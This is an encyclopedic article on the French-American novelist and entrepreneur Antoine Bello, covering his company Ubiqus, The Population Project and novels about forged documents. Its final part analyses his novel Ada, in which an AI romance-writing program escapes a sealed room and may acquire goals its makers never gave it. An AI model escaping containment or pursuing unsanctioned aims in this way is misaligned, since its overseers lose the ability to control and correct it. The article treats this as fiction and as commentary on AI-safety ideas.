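# Antoine Bello: entrepreneur, novelist and author of Ada

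## Bello's business career, move to New York and nonprofit work

Antoine Bello is a French-American novelist and entrepreneur who was born in Boston on 25 March 1970. He writes in French and publishes with the Paris house Gallimard. Much of his fiction is about invented stories that people believe, and *Ada* (2016) is about an AI program built to write romance novels. Before he wrote full time, he ran Ubiqus, a company that sold minutes, transcripts and translations. In 2021 he founded The Population Project, a nonprofit that set out to record the name of every living person.

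The fullest account of this career in Bello's own words is an interview with Thomas Gauthier, a professor at EM Lyon Business School, for Gauthier's podcast Remarquable. The episode is undated but was probably recorded in early 2023, since the two men discuss ChatGPT as a novelty and a French pension reform still before parliament. Bello divides his working life into 15 years running a company he created, about ten years of full-time writing, and then philanthropy. The variety was deliberate; he told Gauthier that he had always liked the idea of working across fields and did not want to spend fifty years as only a scientist or only a writer.

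### Ubiqus

Bello graduated from HEC, one of France's leading business schools, and went into business in his early twenties or younger. According to TWST's *Antoine Bello* (2001), an interview from a series with chief executives, he started Ubiqus in 1991 and took it from two people to 200 in nine years. By then he was 30 and also taught entrepreneurship at HEC, and Ubiqus had a Paris stock-market ticker. He described its business as "infosourcing", evidently a blend of "information" and "outsourcing".

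Ubiqus at first specialised in taking minutes of meetings, according to Goodwin's *EMZ Partners sells the Ubiqus group to Acolad* (2022), a notice from the law firm that advised Ubiqus's later owners. 4D, which supplied the company's database software, also lists transcription and translation among the original services in a customer story from about 2011. Clients included companies in the CAC 40, the main French share index, as well as town halls and works councils, the bodies through which French employees deal with management. The CAC 40 companies had to produce certain documents by law. Such clients need an exact record of their meetings, and the people attending are too busy to keep one.

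The work required good writers and tight logistics, because clients wanted their documents fast. One of the founding managers, whom 4D does not name, had built the company's order system himself without training in computing. By 2011 that system followed each job from quote to invoice, sent reminders when something was late, and let Ubiqus assign work to whoever was best qualified, whether in France, England or Ireland. The company had also moved, through mergers and purchases, into software for events and personalised badges, but minutes, transcripts and translations still brought in 70% of its revenue.

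Sources disagree about who founded Ubiqus. Bello says he created it, and TWST calls it "his company". The financial site Zonebourse credits only Hugues Robert, also giving the year as 1991. Other biographical accounts call Bello a co-founder, which best fits the other evidence, because the company began with two people and 4D's phrase "one of the founding managers" implies at least two founders. Robert may have been the other founder, though none of these accounts names both men.

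Ubiqus was probably founded in 1991, the year given by TWST, Goodwin and 4D. TWST's profile is the strongest evidence of the three because it dates from Bello's time in charge. *Ekkio Capital, Indigo Capital SAS and Quilvest Capital Partners Exits Ubiqus*, from the deal database Mergr, gives 1989 instead. 4D adds that Ubiqus celebrated its twentieth birthday in July 2011. If the company started in July 1991, a sale in the first half of 2007 would have come between 15 and 16 years later, so Bello's "15 years" may be correct.

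Bello moved to the New York area in 2002 and sold Ubiqus in 2007. The company kept growing under its next president, Vincent Nguyen, and by 2011 it had 460 staff, revenue of €55 million and subsidiaries in England, Ireland, Spain, the United States and Canada. It expanded in Canada by buying Société Gamma, a supplier to the Canadian government's Translation Bureau, in 2011 and later a Montreal agency with 30 full-time staff, according to the trade publication Slator's *Ubiqus Buys Textualis to Grow Private Sector Business in Canada*.

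Private-equity firms, which buy companies to resell them at a profit, held large stakes in Ubiqus during these years. According to Mergr, Ekkio Capital and Quilvest Capital Partners sold their holdings in November 2014, while Indigo Capital, already an investor, reinvested. EMZ Partners was the lead investor by March 2022, when Acolad, a larger French rival, bought Ubiqus. Slator's *Acolad Buys Translation Agency Ubiqus* reports that Ubiqus had about 550 employees and €70 million in revenue for 2021, compared with €260 million for Acolad. The parties did not disclose the price, and Nguyen left when the company was sold.

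By that time Ubiqus was also building software to do some of the work it had always paid people to do. It worked with a Harvard research group and the translation-software firm Systran on OpenNMT, an open-source translation program released in 2017 that learns from examples, and it developed its own speech recognition software. It still employed more than 120 in-house writers. All this happened after Bello left, but the industry in which he made his money was among the early ones to use software that processes language.

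Acolad has since dropped the Ubiqus name and now sells the services under its own brand. Acolad has signed a binding agreement to become part of RWS, which sells AI-based language and content technology. The law firm Slaughter and May, which is advising RWS, expects the deal to close by the end of March 2027.

### Full-time writing and support for Wikipedia

Gallimard published Bello's first book, the story collection *Les Funambules*, in 1996, eleven years before he sold the company in 2007. *Les Falsificateurs*, the first volume of the trilogy that made his name, came out the same year as the sale. Over the next decade he wrote most of the dozen novels he counts as his work. France made him a knight of the Order of Arts and Letters in 2015. By the time he spoke to Gauthier, he described his writing career in the past tense, saying "J'ai été écrivain" ("I have been a writer").

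Bello created Rankopedia, a ranking website that no longer exists. He invests in some start-ups, partly to keep up with new technology and partly to mentor young managers. He also gives money to investigative journalism and to groups that work for transparency in public life.

Wikipedia is the cause closest to Bello. Since 2014 he has given his royalties to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind the encyclopedia, and has urged his readers to support it too. He has also donated to the Wikimedia Endowment, a permanent fund for the foundation's projects. He is drawn partly by the volunteers, who get nothing for work that is sometimes enormous. The more specific reason he gives in the Gauthier interview concerns how people who disagree come to write a sentence together.

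Bello's example is the Wikipedia article on Donald Trump. If someone adds an insult, it disappears within seconds, and so does a claim that Trump is a genius. The article keeps the plain facts about his property business, his television show, and the elections he won and lost. On Trump's character, a Republican and a Democrat are both waiting to delete whatever they find unfair, so the writer has to find wording that neither can reject and support it with a newspaper article. Bello suggests a sentence saying that Trump's blunt speech, for all its excesses, reached a large part of the electorate. People may not enjoy reading that, he says, but it is not false. He calls this forced compromise between opponents the very definition of civilisation, and thinks Wikipedia alone would have justified the internet.

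Bello's enthusiasm comes from a worry, present throughout the conversation, that reason may have stopped gaining ground. He cites the many Americans who reject evolution, and a French pension debate in which, as he saw it, one side kept making concessions while the other rejected every possible remedy because it disliked the facts. But he does not want anyone silenced. He starts his list of historical landmarks with the Church's condemnation of Galileo in 1633, and argues that science needs wrong opinions as well as right ones, and that only evidence should be used to decide between them. The list ends with Wikipedia, the landmark he offers as grounds for optimism.

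This account of Wikipedia is true of its busiest pages but less true of the rest, because it depends on having active editors who disagree. An article on an American president has them at every hour, while an article on a minor company or a forgotten local dispute may have a single interested editor and nobody to object. The only check on such pages is then the requirement to cite a source.

### The Population Project

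Bello founded The Population Project in 2021 to collect the full name, date of birth and place of birth of every living person. He describes this as a titanic undertaking, doomed "at best to failure, at worst to ridicule". He borrowed from Wikipedia its reliance on volunteers, its privacy policy and its practice of asking for as little information as possible.

The founding team argued at the start over what each person's entry should contain, and decided to include only the facts of birth. Bello says the project covers nothing about a person from a minute after birth onward. Entries leave out occupation, languages and achievements. They also leave out the parents' names, so nobody can use them to build a family tree.

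The names come from lists that other bodies have made public. In *The Population Project*, its volunteer notice on Idealist, the organisation asks for helpers in every part of the world to find large lists, and suggests electoral records, exam results, sports federations, high-school graduations and medical societies. It promises tools and training, and warns that the hunt is addictive. The available lists vary greatly by country. Bello told Gauthier that France publishes the results of the baccalauréat, its school-leaving exam, but never birth certificates, whereas some American states publish birth records and the names and salaries of public employees. In parts of South America he had found lists of people vaccinated against Covid and people on welfare. The project was then working mainly on the Western hemisphere, to keep to one alphabet.

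With this method, somebody who sits an exam, votes and joins a judo federation can be listed three times, perhaps with three spellings. The list can also never be fully up to date, because people are born and die every day. Bello says the database will always be wrong and full of duplicates, and that he likes it that way. He thinks of it as a work of art permanently off balance, and says this motivates him, perhaps more than any practical use. He pays a good part of the software and collection costs himself.

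The volunteer notice also presents the project as a memorial and a resource for historians and genealogists, since most people are forgotten within a generation or two. Bello himself says that a human being's first right is to have others acknowledge that he or she exists, and he credits the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges with the thought that whatever has no name does not exist. He also compares humanity to the owners of a block of flats, who begin by listing the residents when the building has a problem. Everybody says that "we" must act on shared problems such as climate change, he argues, but nobody has listed who "we" are.

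Bello estimates that about a billion people, many of them in India, Pakistan and Nigeria, have no identity papers and therefore cannot vote or leave their country. Recognition would matter most to them, but they are also the least likely to appear on an electoral roll, an exam list or the register of a medical society. A project that copies existing lists will reach them last, if at all, unless their governments register them first, as Bello urges states to do.

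The other difficulty is privacy. Banks and public offices use a date and place of birth to verify identity, so a worldwide file of them would help fraudsters as well as genealogists. Bello responds by asking who benefits from keeping civil registers closed. He says he does not mind the world knowing that Antoine Bello, born on 25 March 1970, exists, so long as the register gives no way to contact him and leaves out his salary, job, religion and race. He suspects that the secrecy mostly suits governments, because no state wants to help a rival's intelligence service, some (like China and North Korea) guard their population figures, and others would be ashamed to show how many of their people they have failed to count.

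That may well be right about governments, but it does not fully answer the objection. A novelist whose birthday is already public loses little privacy by appearing on such a list. For a member of a persecuted minority, however, a surname and a birthplace can be enough to reveal the religion or ethnicity that the entry leaves out, and someone hiding from a violent relative may not want to be on any list. Borrowing from Wikipedia helps less than it seems to, because its privacy policy mainly covers the data of its readers and editors, not the people its articles describe. When asked to imagine the register complete, Bello said that people used it well in some futures and badly in others, and that in most of them it changed very little.

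In 2023 he was still asking for volunteers and spoke of a database that might one day hold five to eight billion entries. By December 2025 the project's home page carried a notice that its activities were temporarily suspended.

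## The novels and how they make invented stories believable

Bello's first book, *Les Funambules* ("The Tightrope Walkers", 1996), contains five stories and won the Prix littéraire de la vocation, a French award for young writers. One of the stories had already won a prize in 1993, when he was 22 or 23 and running a company. The collection includes "Le dossier Krybolski" ("The Krybolski File"), and Bello returned to files in later books. Two of his later novels consist almost entirely of documents, and the heroes of his trilogy forge documents for a living.

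### The jigsaw novel

*Éloge de la pièce manquante* (1998), Bello's first novel, is a murder mystery set in a largely invented world of competitive jigsaw-solving. The tycoon Charles Wallerstein has turned speed puzzling into a professional sport that draws enormous crowds. The older Puzzology Society looks down on him and prefers to theorise. In 1995 somebody murders five people from this world in five months, takes a limb from each, and leaves a Polaroid of the matching limb of an unidentified person.

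Carlson (2002), in *Enigma . . . puzzle . . . solution*, a review for *The Spectator*, describes the book as a triptych. "The Enigma" covers the murders, "The Puzzle" has 48 pieces of evidence, of which the 48th is missing, and "The Solution" names the killer. If the first and last parts count as one piece each, the book has fifty pieces. They include press articles, interviews, obituaries, letters and many sets of meeting minutes, all out of chronological order and with no narrator to connect them. Readers, like the characters, have to work out how the pieces fit together.

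The novels are believable largely because of their useless detail. One document is an extract from a doctoral thesis, with a footnote describing a 1931 puzzle made of 441 mahogany cubes. The footnote includes the puzzle's dimensions, its lacquered box and a warning that the booklet does not contain the solutions. None of this helps to solve the murders. In *Alternate Facts and Reality Effects in Antoine Bello’s Roman américain*, Willging explains such details through the critic Roland Barthes's idea of the "reality effect", in which details that serve no purpose in the plot make a text seem real because life is full of them. She adds that too many have the opposite effect. The Puzzology Society runs an experiment in which one mason builds a wall while another takes it down from the other end, and by the end of the thirteen-page illustrated report on it, any reader can see that it is a joke.

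Helen Stevenson's English translation, *The Missing Piece*, came out in Britain in 2002 and in the United States in 2003. Steven Poole reviewed it for *The Guardian* when it appeared in Britain. Kirkus Reviews praised its satire of sport, academia and vast fortunes but found the characters thin. Publishers Weekly called the conceit clever but thought the intrigue weakened, and warned that some readers would find such a closed world claustrophobic. In France, the novel had been first runner-up for the Prix Novembre.

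Carlson complained that all the documents sound alike. Bello, who took minutes for a living, wrote very funny ones, but he used the same dry tone for newspaper articles and television commentary. The sameness reminded Carlson of a puzzle in the novel whose 1,000 squares are all the same shade of blue. It matters more here than it would in an ordinary novel, because documents that agree are convincing when different people seem to have written them. If all 47 sound like Bello, they read as one person's account.

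### The Falsificateurs trilogy

*Les Falsificateurs* (2007), *Les Éclaireurs* (2009) and *Les Producteurs* (2015) follow a young Icelander, Sliv Dartunghuver, through the ranks of the CFR. Sliv narrates the first volume, so the reader never knows more than he does. Gunnar Eriksson, his boss at a consulting firm that serves as a front, recruits him but refuses to tell him who runs the CFR, when it began or what it is for. Gunnar says nobody is sure what the letters stand for, though most members take them to mean Consortium de Falsification du Réel ("Consortium for the Falsification of Reality").

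In the 2009 study *Vraisemblance du mensonge et falsification des sources*, Schube Coquereau compares the CFR to a multinational company. At the top are the Plan, which decides the general direction, the General Inspectorate, which enforces the rules, and Special Operations, fewer than a hundred people who step in when the CFR is in danger. Specialist offices around the world handle the other work. Stuttgart supplies characters, Berlin legends and Grenoble imaginary authors, while Madras specialises in tampering with population figures. A recruit begins as a "candide", becomes a "bizuth" (French student slang for a first-year) and then climbs through three classes of agent. The best go on to an academy in Siberia, disguised as a language institute, and a few of its graduates can hope for a post in one of the three top departments. Sliv makes his name early by winning the prize for best first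 file at a gathering in Honolulu.

Every falsification needs a story and sources to support it. Sliv has a talent for stories, while his colleague and rival Lena Thorsen, who is cold and exact, is the expert on sources. An agent may invent a person, a book or an event and then slip traces of it into real archives, such as a civil register, a newspaper or a database of earthquakes. In the novels, Laika, the Soviet space dog, is a hoax that only the CFR knows about.

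The CFR gives each story two marks out of ten. "Scope" measures how well the story can produce concrete consequences that the CFR considers good. "Security" measures how safe it is from exposure, which depends less on the forger's skill than on the subject's period, how much the press cares about it, and how many living specialists it has.

In Honolulu, Sliv also attends a seminar on why people believe stories, and the trainees come up with four answers. Belief depends on who is telling the story. People more easily believe a story that confirms what they already think. They also more easily believe one they like, so the teller has to suit it to the audience. Finally, some stories are only starting points, which groups take over, alter and embellish until even sceptics believe them.

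The Vinland map shows the whole method, partly because the scheme goes wrong. Around 1950, an agent named Ole Gabriel Hagen sets out to have the Vikings credited, instead of Columbus, with discovering America. His story builds on medieval Icelandic sagas, which tell of voyages to a western land called Vinland. It still lacks a document, so Hagen relies on a forged world map that supposedly predates 1492.

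From then on the story and the map support each other. The map provides documentary evidence for the legend, and the legend explains why anybody before Columbus would have drawn such a map. Historians who doubt either the map or the sagas find that the two agree, but this proves nothing, because a forger could have used the sagas to draw the map.

The plan looks fairly safe by the CFR's standards, because the voyages took place a thousand years ago and few people are experts on medieval maps. But those standards only cover what people know at the time, and later laboratory methods put the plan in danger. Radiocarbon dating comes into use, and analysts find a substance in the ink that has existed for only about a century. Special Operations has great trouble keeping investigators from tracing the map to its source.

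Sliv then discovers in the historical record that two Norwegian explorers found the ruins of a Viking village at L'Anse aux Meadows in Newfoundland in 1960. The Vikings had landed in North America five centuries before Columbus, so Hagen's story was true even though his source was false. Gunnar likes to say that the CFR sometimes only gets ahead of history.

Apart from the CFR, most of this is real. Yale University owns the Vinland Map, presented it to the public in 1965 and declared it a fake in 2021 because of a titanium compound in the ink. Nobody has identified the forger for certain, so Bello supplied one. A reader who looks up the map will find that much of the novel is accurate, just as a CFR file is meant to hold up when someone checks it.

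Schube Coquereau reads *Les Falsificateurs* as a reply to "storytelling", which the French writer Christian Salmon attacked as a weapon of marketing and politics in a book published the same year as the novel. In his view, people accept a story more because they are inclined to believe what they hear than because they have examined it, and they don't believe historical facts until a story gives them substance. He sees the novel as a theory of plausibility in fictional form, and admits that its psychological plot is rather thin.

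The Vinland case supports his view of how the deception works, since neither the map nor the legend would have persuaded many people alone, but it does not support his view of how the deception ends. He takes the case to show that nobody can determine reality objectively, yet laboratory tests settled the question of the map and archaeology settled the question of the Vikings, regardless of what people wished to believe. He also calls it an ideal illustration of what the philosopher Karl Popper named the Oedipus effect, in which a prediction influences the event it predicts. But Hagen's map did not put the ruins in Newfoundland, where they had lain for more than nine hundred years. In real life, explorers found the site five years before Yale presented the map, so the map's fame cannot have prompted the search.

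His other long example suits his argument better. Sliv writes a file about the Bushmen of Botswana that grows into a "saga", the CFR's word for a story that agents keep going by regularly adding files. The CFR advises recruits to cite its earlier inventions, so that each one makes the others look more solid. Years later, Sliv goes to Botswana to continue the story himself. He has to give up because the people there have their own aims and he cannot control what they do with the situation he created. This is the last of the seminar's four answers seen from the forger's side, since an author loses control of a story when other people take it over.

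### Fake news, Borges and Asimov

*Les Éclaireurs* won the Prix France Culture-Télérama in 2009. It follows Sliv through the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the American government's case for war in Iraq, which was based on weapons that did not exist. The trilogy dealt with political falsehoods well before Donald Trump's election in 2016 made "fake news" an everyday phrase.

On 19 January 2017, the day before Trump took office, the Montreal newspaper *Le Devoir* published an article on Bello with a headline about the American election outdoing his fictions. Three days later, Trump's adviser Kellyanne Conway defended a false claim about the size of the inauguration crowd as "alternative facts". In September, the French edition of *Slate* recommended Bello's books to anyone who wanted to understand fake news. Bello gave interviews to the Canadian and French press.

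The comparison is only partly right. CFR agents assume that somebody will check the archive, and they do most of their work with that person in mind. Many of the false stories of 2016 and 2017 had no real sources and spread anyway, because they pleased people who already agreed with them. The Honolulu seminar explains this well, but the forged registers are irrelevant to it. Schube Coquereau had already noticed in 2009 that the first novel left out the internet and rolling news, which surprised him given Bello's other profession.

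Bello told Gauthier on Remarquable that people have a right to their own opinion but that there is only one version of the facts. The title of another interview, *The Truth Does Not Exist* (2019), does not sum up his views. He gave that interview after a conference talk in Florida, partly about the role of fiction in creating truth.

Bello believes that stories compete. He spoke to Gauthier of a "capitalism of stories", in which good ones find an audience and spread like viruses. When he hears a piece of news, he first asks whether it would make a good story, and he insists that this does not make him a conspiracy theorist. One of his examples is the story Americans tell about their country, which puts the War of Independence at the centre and leaves the massacre of the indigenous population in the background. He says that, judged as a manager would judge it, the story works very well because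 it produces people who work hard and are ready to die for their country.

All this may explain why a story spreads, but it has no bearing on whether the story is true, and Bello sometimes confuses the two. He finds the film label "based on a true story" idiotic, because whatever a brain can invent may happen one day. He uses this idea in the plot about Hagen's Vikings, a forgery that archaeologists later vindicate. But for every such forgery, there must be a great many that archaeologists will never vindicate.

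Bello traces this way of thinking to "The Library of Babel", a story by Borges about a library that holds every possible book of a fixed length. Each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 characters per line drawn from 25 symbols, which makes 25^1,312,000 different books, a number more than 1.8 million digits long. Bello says the library contains two copies of the same story that differ only in the colour of a hat on page 142. It also contains every true history, along with its denial. Bello concludes that the events in front of us are just one story among others. But nobody could pick out the true history by reading the books, because that takes evidence from outside the library, such as a test on some ink.

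Bello read Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* (1951) when he was 15 or 16. Its hero, Hari Seldon, founds "psychohistory", a statistical science that treats history as the result of many trends, allows for chance, and uses the past to forecast the future. Bello says the book shaped his idea of how groups in a society fight over large questions, each for its own reasons. He gives global warming as an example. He read a good deal about it for *Les Falsificateurs* because he thought the camps in that debate were ready to use stories to support their theories.

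Bello may also have taken part of the trilogy's plot from Asimov. Seldon sends a colony of scholars to a remote planet to write an encyclopedia, and their successors learn only fifty years later that the encyclopedia was a pretext. Sliv also works for years on a plan whose purpose his superiors keep from him.

### The other novels and Vlad Eisinger

Several of Bello's other novels deal with belief in different ways. *Enquête sur la disparition d'Émilie Brunet* (2010), a tribute to Agatha Christie and Edgar Allan Poe, follows a detective who can no longer form new memories and has to trust his own notes. *L'homme qui s'envola* (2017), which won the Prix Version Femina, is about a businessman who fakes his death. *Scherbius (et moi)* (2018) is about a psychiatrist whose patient is an impostor, and the French Association of Psychiatry gave Bello its Prix Charles Brisset.

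*Roman américain* (2014) is closer to the trilogy. Its subject is life settlement, a business in which investors buy the life insurance policies of old or sick people, pay the premiums, and collect the money when the person dies. Bello tells the story through newspaper articles by the journalist Vlad Eisinger; the diary of Vlad's old college friend Dan Siver, an unsuccessful novelist in Florida; and the rude emails the two send each other. Willging points out that the articles list invented firms beside Deutsche Bank and Credit Suisse, so that the real names make the invented ones look real.

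To avoid working on his book, Dan edits the Wikipedia article on the Austrian writer Hermann Broch and adds, with no evidence, that Broch was a friend of the novelist Leo Perutz. Later he claims they were half-brothers because Perutz's father had an affair with Broch's mother. He also claims that Broch swore Perutz to secrecy, which would explain why no scholar has heard of the relationship.

When a Wikipedia editor asks for a source, Dan invents an international group of scholars and, with his niece's help, gives each of them a Facebook profile. He eventually believes in the kinship himself and leaves it to historians to prove him wrong. With a computer, he has done the work of several CFR offices. He has also found a weakness in Wikipedia, which Bello admires. Its demand for sources is little protection against someone who can invent them.

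Dan and Vlad end their emails with anagrams of famous writers' names. In the last line of the novel, Dan asks whether Vlad has had any news of Vlad Eisinger. "Vlad Eisinger" is an anagram of "Daniel G. Siver": Vlad, the journalist, is an invention of Dan, the novelist. The title of Dan's work in progress, *Ariane Cimmaron*, is also an anagram, of *Roman américain*. Willging argues that Bello builds up realism and then dismantles it to make readers sceptical of all documents, including his own. This depends on readers solving the anagram of Vlad's name, since those who miss it will finish the book still believing he is real.

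Six years later, Bello published *Du rififi à Wall Street* (2020) with Vlad Eisinger's name on the cover as author and his own only as translator from English. Pouyaud (2024), in *Le style « rêvé » du roman policier dans trois parodies du XXIe siècle*, confirms that Bello wrote it and that Eisinger is the character from *Roman américain*. In the foreword, Bello explains how he came to translate and publish his friend's book after Vlad disappeared, and in the afterword he guesses at what had become of him. He also persuaded Gallimard to bring back the old design of its Série Noire crime series for this one book.

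In the novel a tycoon, Kenneth Tar, hires Vlad to write his biography and then drops him. Vlad turns the experience into a thriller for a series whose books must have a pitch of under ten words, chapters of no more than six pages and at least one sex scene. His hero, Tom Capote, discovers that a tycoon is a crook and has to run from the man's thugs. After the thriller becomes a huge success, the same things start happening to Vlad, who copes much less heroically than Tom. He realises that, like Hagen, he has invented something true, because Tar is really committing the fraud in the book.

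Pouyaud sees the disguise as Bello's farewell to literature, since this was the last of his twelve novels (a count that must include the stories of *Les Funambules*). In his closing words as translator, Bello hopes that Vlad will find in his new life the peace he looked for but didn't find in literature.

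## How Bello came to write about artificial intelligence, and the novel Ada

Bello liked researching, outlining and even editing his novels, but he told Gauthier on Remarquable that drafting them had always caused him great suffering. He kept strict hours and wrote all day, because he dreaded drafting so much that he would otherwise never have sat down to do it. His 2016 novel, *Ada*, began with something he noticed at his desk.

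Bello worked from a very detailed outline, so he already knew which character would question which and what they would tell each other, and only had to find the words. With his fingers above the keyboard, he noticed that he was reasoning much as he would have programmed a computer to do the job.

### Choosing a word for a battered car

Bello gives the example of starting a chapter. The first sentence has to be strong, so he considers the kinds of opening available. A writer in the tradition of the *roman noir*, or hard-boiled crime novel, might begin with clouds gathering over San Francisco. A follower of Jean-Patrick Manchette, a French crime writer who described his characters' actions but not their thoughts, might begin with a man slamming the door of his Peugeot 504. Bello picks whichever better fits the character and the rest of the book.

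Then he builds the sentence, choosing the noun, the verb and the adjective. Suppose the man's car is in a terrible state. Bello first thinks of "pourrie" ("rotten"). The word would be acceptable in a novel, but he rejects it because it doesn't suit what he is trying to do here. He considers "déglinguée" ("clapped-out"), or saying that the car had seen better days. If he is still unhappy, he consults a bank of synonyms, which he says ChatGPT would have done from the start and far more easily. Finally, he considers whether the word fits the period. "Déglinguée" may have gone out of use, or, if the story takes place in the 1970s, it may not yet have been common.

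A programmer could have automated much of this in 2016. A thesaurus would supply the candidates, and a dated collection of books and newspapers would show how often each word appeared in 1975. The test for tone is much harder to program because Bello knows that "pourrie" is wrong but gives no rule for deciding this.

In the interview, Bello traces the novel to his own work as a writer and a good deal of reading about AI. Ubiqus, where he employed people to turn speech into good prose by a deadline, would have been another plausible route to the subject.

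### The program that disappears

Bello turned his question into a detective story. Its hero, Frank Logan, looks for missing persons as a police inspector in Palo Alto, in Silicon Valley. He spends most of his time trying to find girls who have fallen into prostitution and going after their pimps, according to a review by Société de Lecture (2016), a members' library in Geneva. One morning the president of the Turing Corporation sends for him because an employee named Ada has vanished from a sealed room. Ada turns out to be a very advanced AI program that writes romance novels.

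The company stands to lose money and a trade secret. Logan has no idea how to look for a program, but Ada, which has escaped, contacts him. They discuss how to write a novel that will sell 100,000 copies and how artificial intelligence compares with human intelligence. They also discuss what would happen to democracy if programs wrote newspaper articles and political speeches as well as love stories.

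The publisher's summary on the Canadian bookselling site Les libraires (*Ada*, 2018) adds that Ada jokes, detects emotions and hopes to win a Pulitzer Prize. The synopsis at Blackwell's, the British bookseller, calls Ada a robot. The other descriptions call it a computer program, which fits the plot better because a robot would have had to go through the door.

Bello probably chose both names deliberately. Ada Lovelace, the English mathematician, wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a computing machine planned by Charles Babbage, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing disputed this in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that machines often surprised him, and that a person's original work might be only the growth of a seed planted by teaching. Bello's Ada is a counterexample to both of Lovelace's claims,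 because it composes new novels and then does something nobody ordered it to do.

### An objective of 100,000 readers

Ada's makers gave it the objective of publishing a romance novel that would reach at least 100,000 readers. This objective is less harmless than it looks, because it specifies a number but nothing about how to reach it. It is also unclear what the number counts, since Bello speaks in the interview first of 100,000 readers and later of 100,000 copies. A library copy may have fifty readers, while a copy bought as a present may have none. A program that counted only copies could succeed by persuading one rich person to buy the whole print run.

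Most of Ada's other abilities help with this objective. A romance has to make people feel something, so a program that can joke and recognise emotions has a better chance of writing one that readers recommend to their friends. Ada would also learn a lot from talking to people, but the company that gave it this objective locked it in a sealed room away from them.

This would explain an escape even if nobody had programmed a desire for freedom. AI-safety researchers call such an aim "instrumental", meaning useful for reaching another goal. Access to more information helps with nearly any goal, so a program might seek it whether its makers wanted it to write love stories or give tax advice.

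Ada's desire for a Pulitzer is harder to explain. Ada may want the prize because it sells books. But Pulitzer juries reward distinction, and a program that cared only about sales would have easier ways to find readers. If Ada wants the prize for its own sake, it has acquired a goal that its makers never gave it.

If Ada is still pursuing its original objective, the company can rewrite that objective and limit what the program may do to achieve it. If Ada has developed its own aims, rewriting the objective may change very little, because the company would first have to find out what the program is now trying to do.

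### Whether anyone should find Ada

According to the publisher's description in the Apple Books listing for the English e-book, *Ada* (2018), Logan's investigation teaches him so much about the powers and dangers of technology that he begins to ask, "should Ada really be found?"

The company wants Ada back because it built the program, sells what Ada writes, and doesn't want a competitor to learn how the program works. The public has a better reason to want somebody in control of Ada. If a program can work out what 100,000 people want from a love story, it may also be able to work out what they want from a politician. The CFR needed offices around the world to fit its forged stories to an audience, and Ada could do much of that work alone. According to Blackwell's synopsis, Ada "appears unstoppable".

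On the other hand, Ada seems a lot like a person. It has opinions, a sense of humour and an ambition, and the English description calls it "she". The resemblance is more uncomfortable because Logan usually looks for girls whom others exploit for money, and his new client kept Ada in a locked room, sold its work and now wants it back. The dangers he discovers may also be a reason not to return Ada, because a company with an interest in selling as much as possible would regain a powerful means of influencing people.

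Logan has to be careful about his sympathy for Ada. Ada's job is to move people, and it can tell what they are feeling, so it would probably win him over whether or not it had feelings of its own. Both Ada and the company have their own interests when they advise him. Bello told Gauthier that he could not yet predict where empathy between a person and a program would lead, but he had already written about it in the novel through Logan, a policeman.

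The question also combines two decisions: whether to find Ada and whether to hand it over to the company. Logan could find Ada and refuse to return it, perhaps by taking it to a court or a public regulator. That would address the worry about a persuasive program at large without rewarding the firm that failed to contain it, but it would not settle whether anyone had the right to switch Ada off. A real program can also exist in many copies, so a detective who recovered one could not be sure there were no others.

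### Reception and the English edition

The Société de Lecture's reviewer praised Bello for thinking seriously about these questions while skilfully handling the conventions of detective fiction. The review is a single paragraph in a selection of books the library recommends to its members, so it is weak evidence of how critics in general received *Ada*. Bello's biographers do not usually list a prize for the novel, although his next two, *L'homme qui s'envola* and *Scherbius (et moi)*, both won one.

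Gallimard published a paperback of *Ada* in its Folio series in May 2018. The English e-book followed on 12 September 2018, at $4.99. Apple Books lists Bello as the publisher, so the English edition had much less commercial support than the novel's title character, whom a Silicon Valley company backs and who has a sales target of 100,000. Most of Bello's novels in English exist only as e-books.

Bello's view of the dangers of AI is known mainly through his fiction. Gauthier mentioned the fear that machines will overtake people while leading up to a question about how writers and machines might work together, and Bello answered that question. His other comments about *Ada* in the conversation concern how people write, read and make decisions. A literary scholar writing about the novel likewise concludes that Ada does more to reveal the automatic side of human creation than to warn of a threat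 from machines.

That reading fits Bello's account of what he learned from the book, but it leaves out much of the plot. Logan's worries about democracy and his doubts about returning Ada would make little sense if the program were only a way of talking about novelists.

### "We think like computers"

Bello says he began *Ada* by wondering what would happen when people programmed computers to think. He finished it a year later with the opposite thought, "nous pensons comme des ordinateurs" ("we think like computers"), which he calls the great revelation of writing the book. He says he now sees a thousand examples a day. He had already noticed something similar about drafting while at the keyboard, and he extended it to thinking in general.

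The example of the battered car does not support so large a claim. Bello lists the choices he is aware of making, but he cannot explain why "déglinguée" came to mind before dozens of other words, or how he recognised that "pourrie" was wrong. Much of a writer's skill probably lies in what he cannot explain. In any case, describing something as a series of steps does not show that it works by following them. An astronomer can calculate next month's position of the moon line by line, even though the moon moves without doing any calculation.

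The resemblance may also have a simpler cause. Bello says he reasoned as he would have programmed an algorithm, and that this was the only way he knew. Someone who writes instructions for choosing an adjective will naturally start with how he believes he chooses one himself. The program will then resemble him because he used himself as the model, however different brains and computers may be.

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, learn from huge amounts of text to estimate which word is likely to come next, rather than following Bello's procedure with a thesaurus and a rule about the 1970s. Tone, character and period can all affect that estimate at once, so a model can avoid an anachronism without checking for one separately. Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more like Bello's procedure. But researchers can't assume that the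 written steps fully explain the answer, just as Bello can't assume that the steps he remembers fully explain his choices.

Bello may still be right, and many philosophers and cognitive scientists also think the brain is a kind of computer. They rely on arguments about how minds represent and process information, and on models of abilities such as vision, rather than on what a novelist notices while writing. Bello's example supports the more modest conclusion that part of drafting is going through alternatives and that a program could take over that part, which is enough for the premise of *Ada*.

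The larger claim led Bello to doubts about free will, which he says still occupy him a great deal. He says the brain's "hardwiring" clearly doesn't program us completely, because experience matters too. He then asks whether two people with the same wiring and exactly the same experiences could make different decisions. Nobody can test this, even with twins, because they never share every experience. Bello is convinced that a different decision would be almost impossible.

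Anyone who believes that the same causes always have the same effects will reach this conclusion, whether or not he thinks the brain is like a computer. A likeness to computers would not be enough to establish it, since programmers can build chance into a program, and Bello himself remarks that ChatGPT gives different answers to the same question. But chance would not give people free will either. If one of the two people turned left because of a random event in a nerve cell, he would be no freer than the one who turned right.

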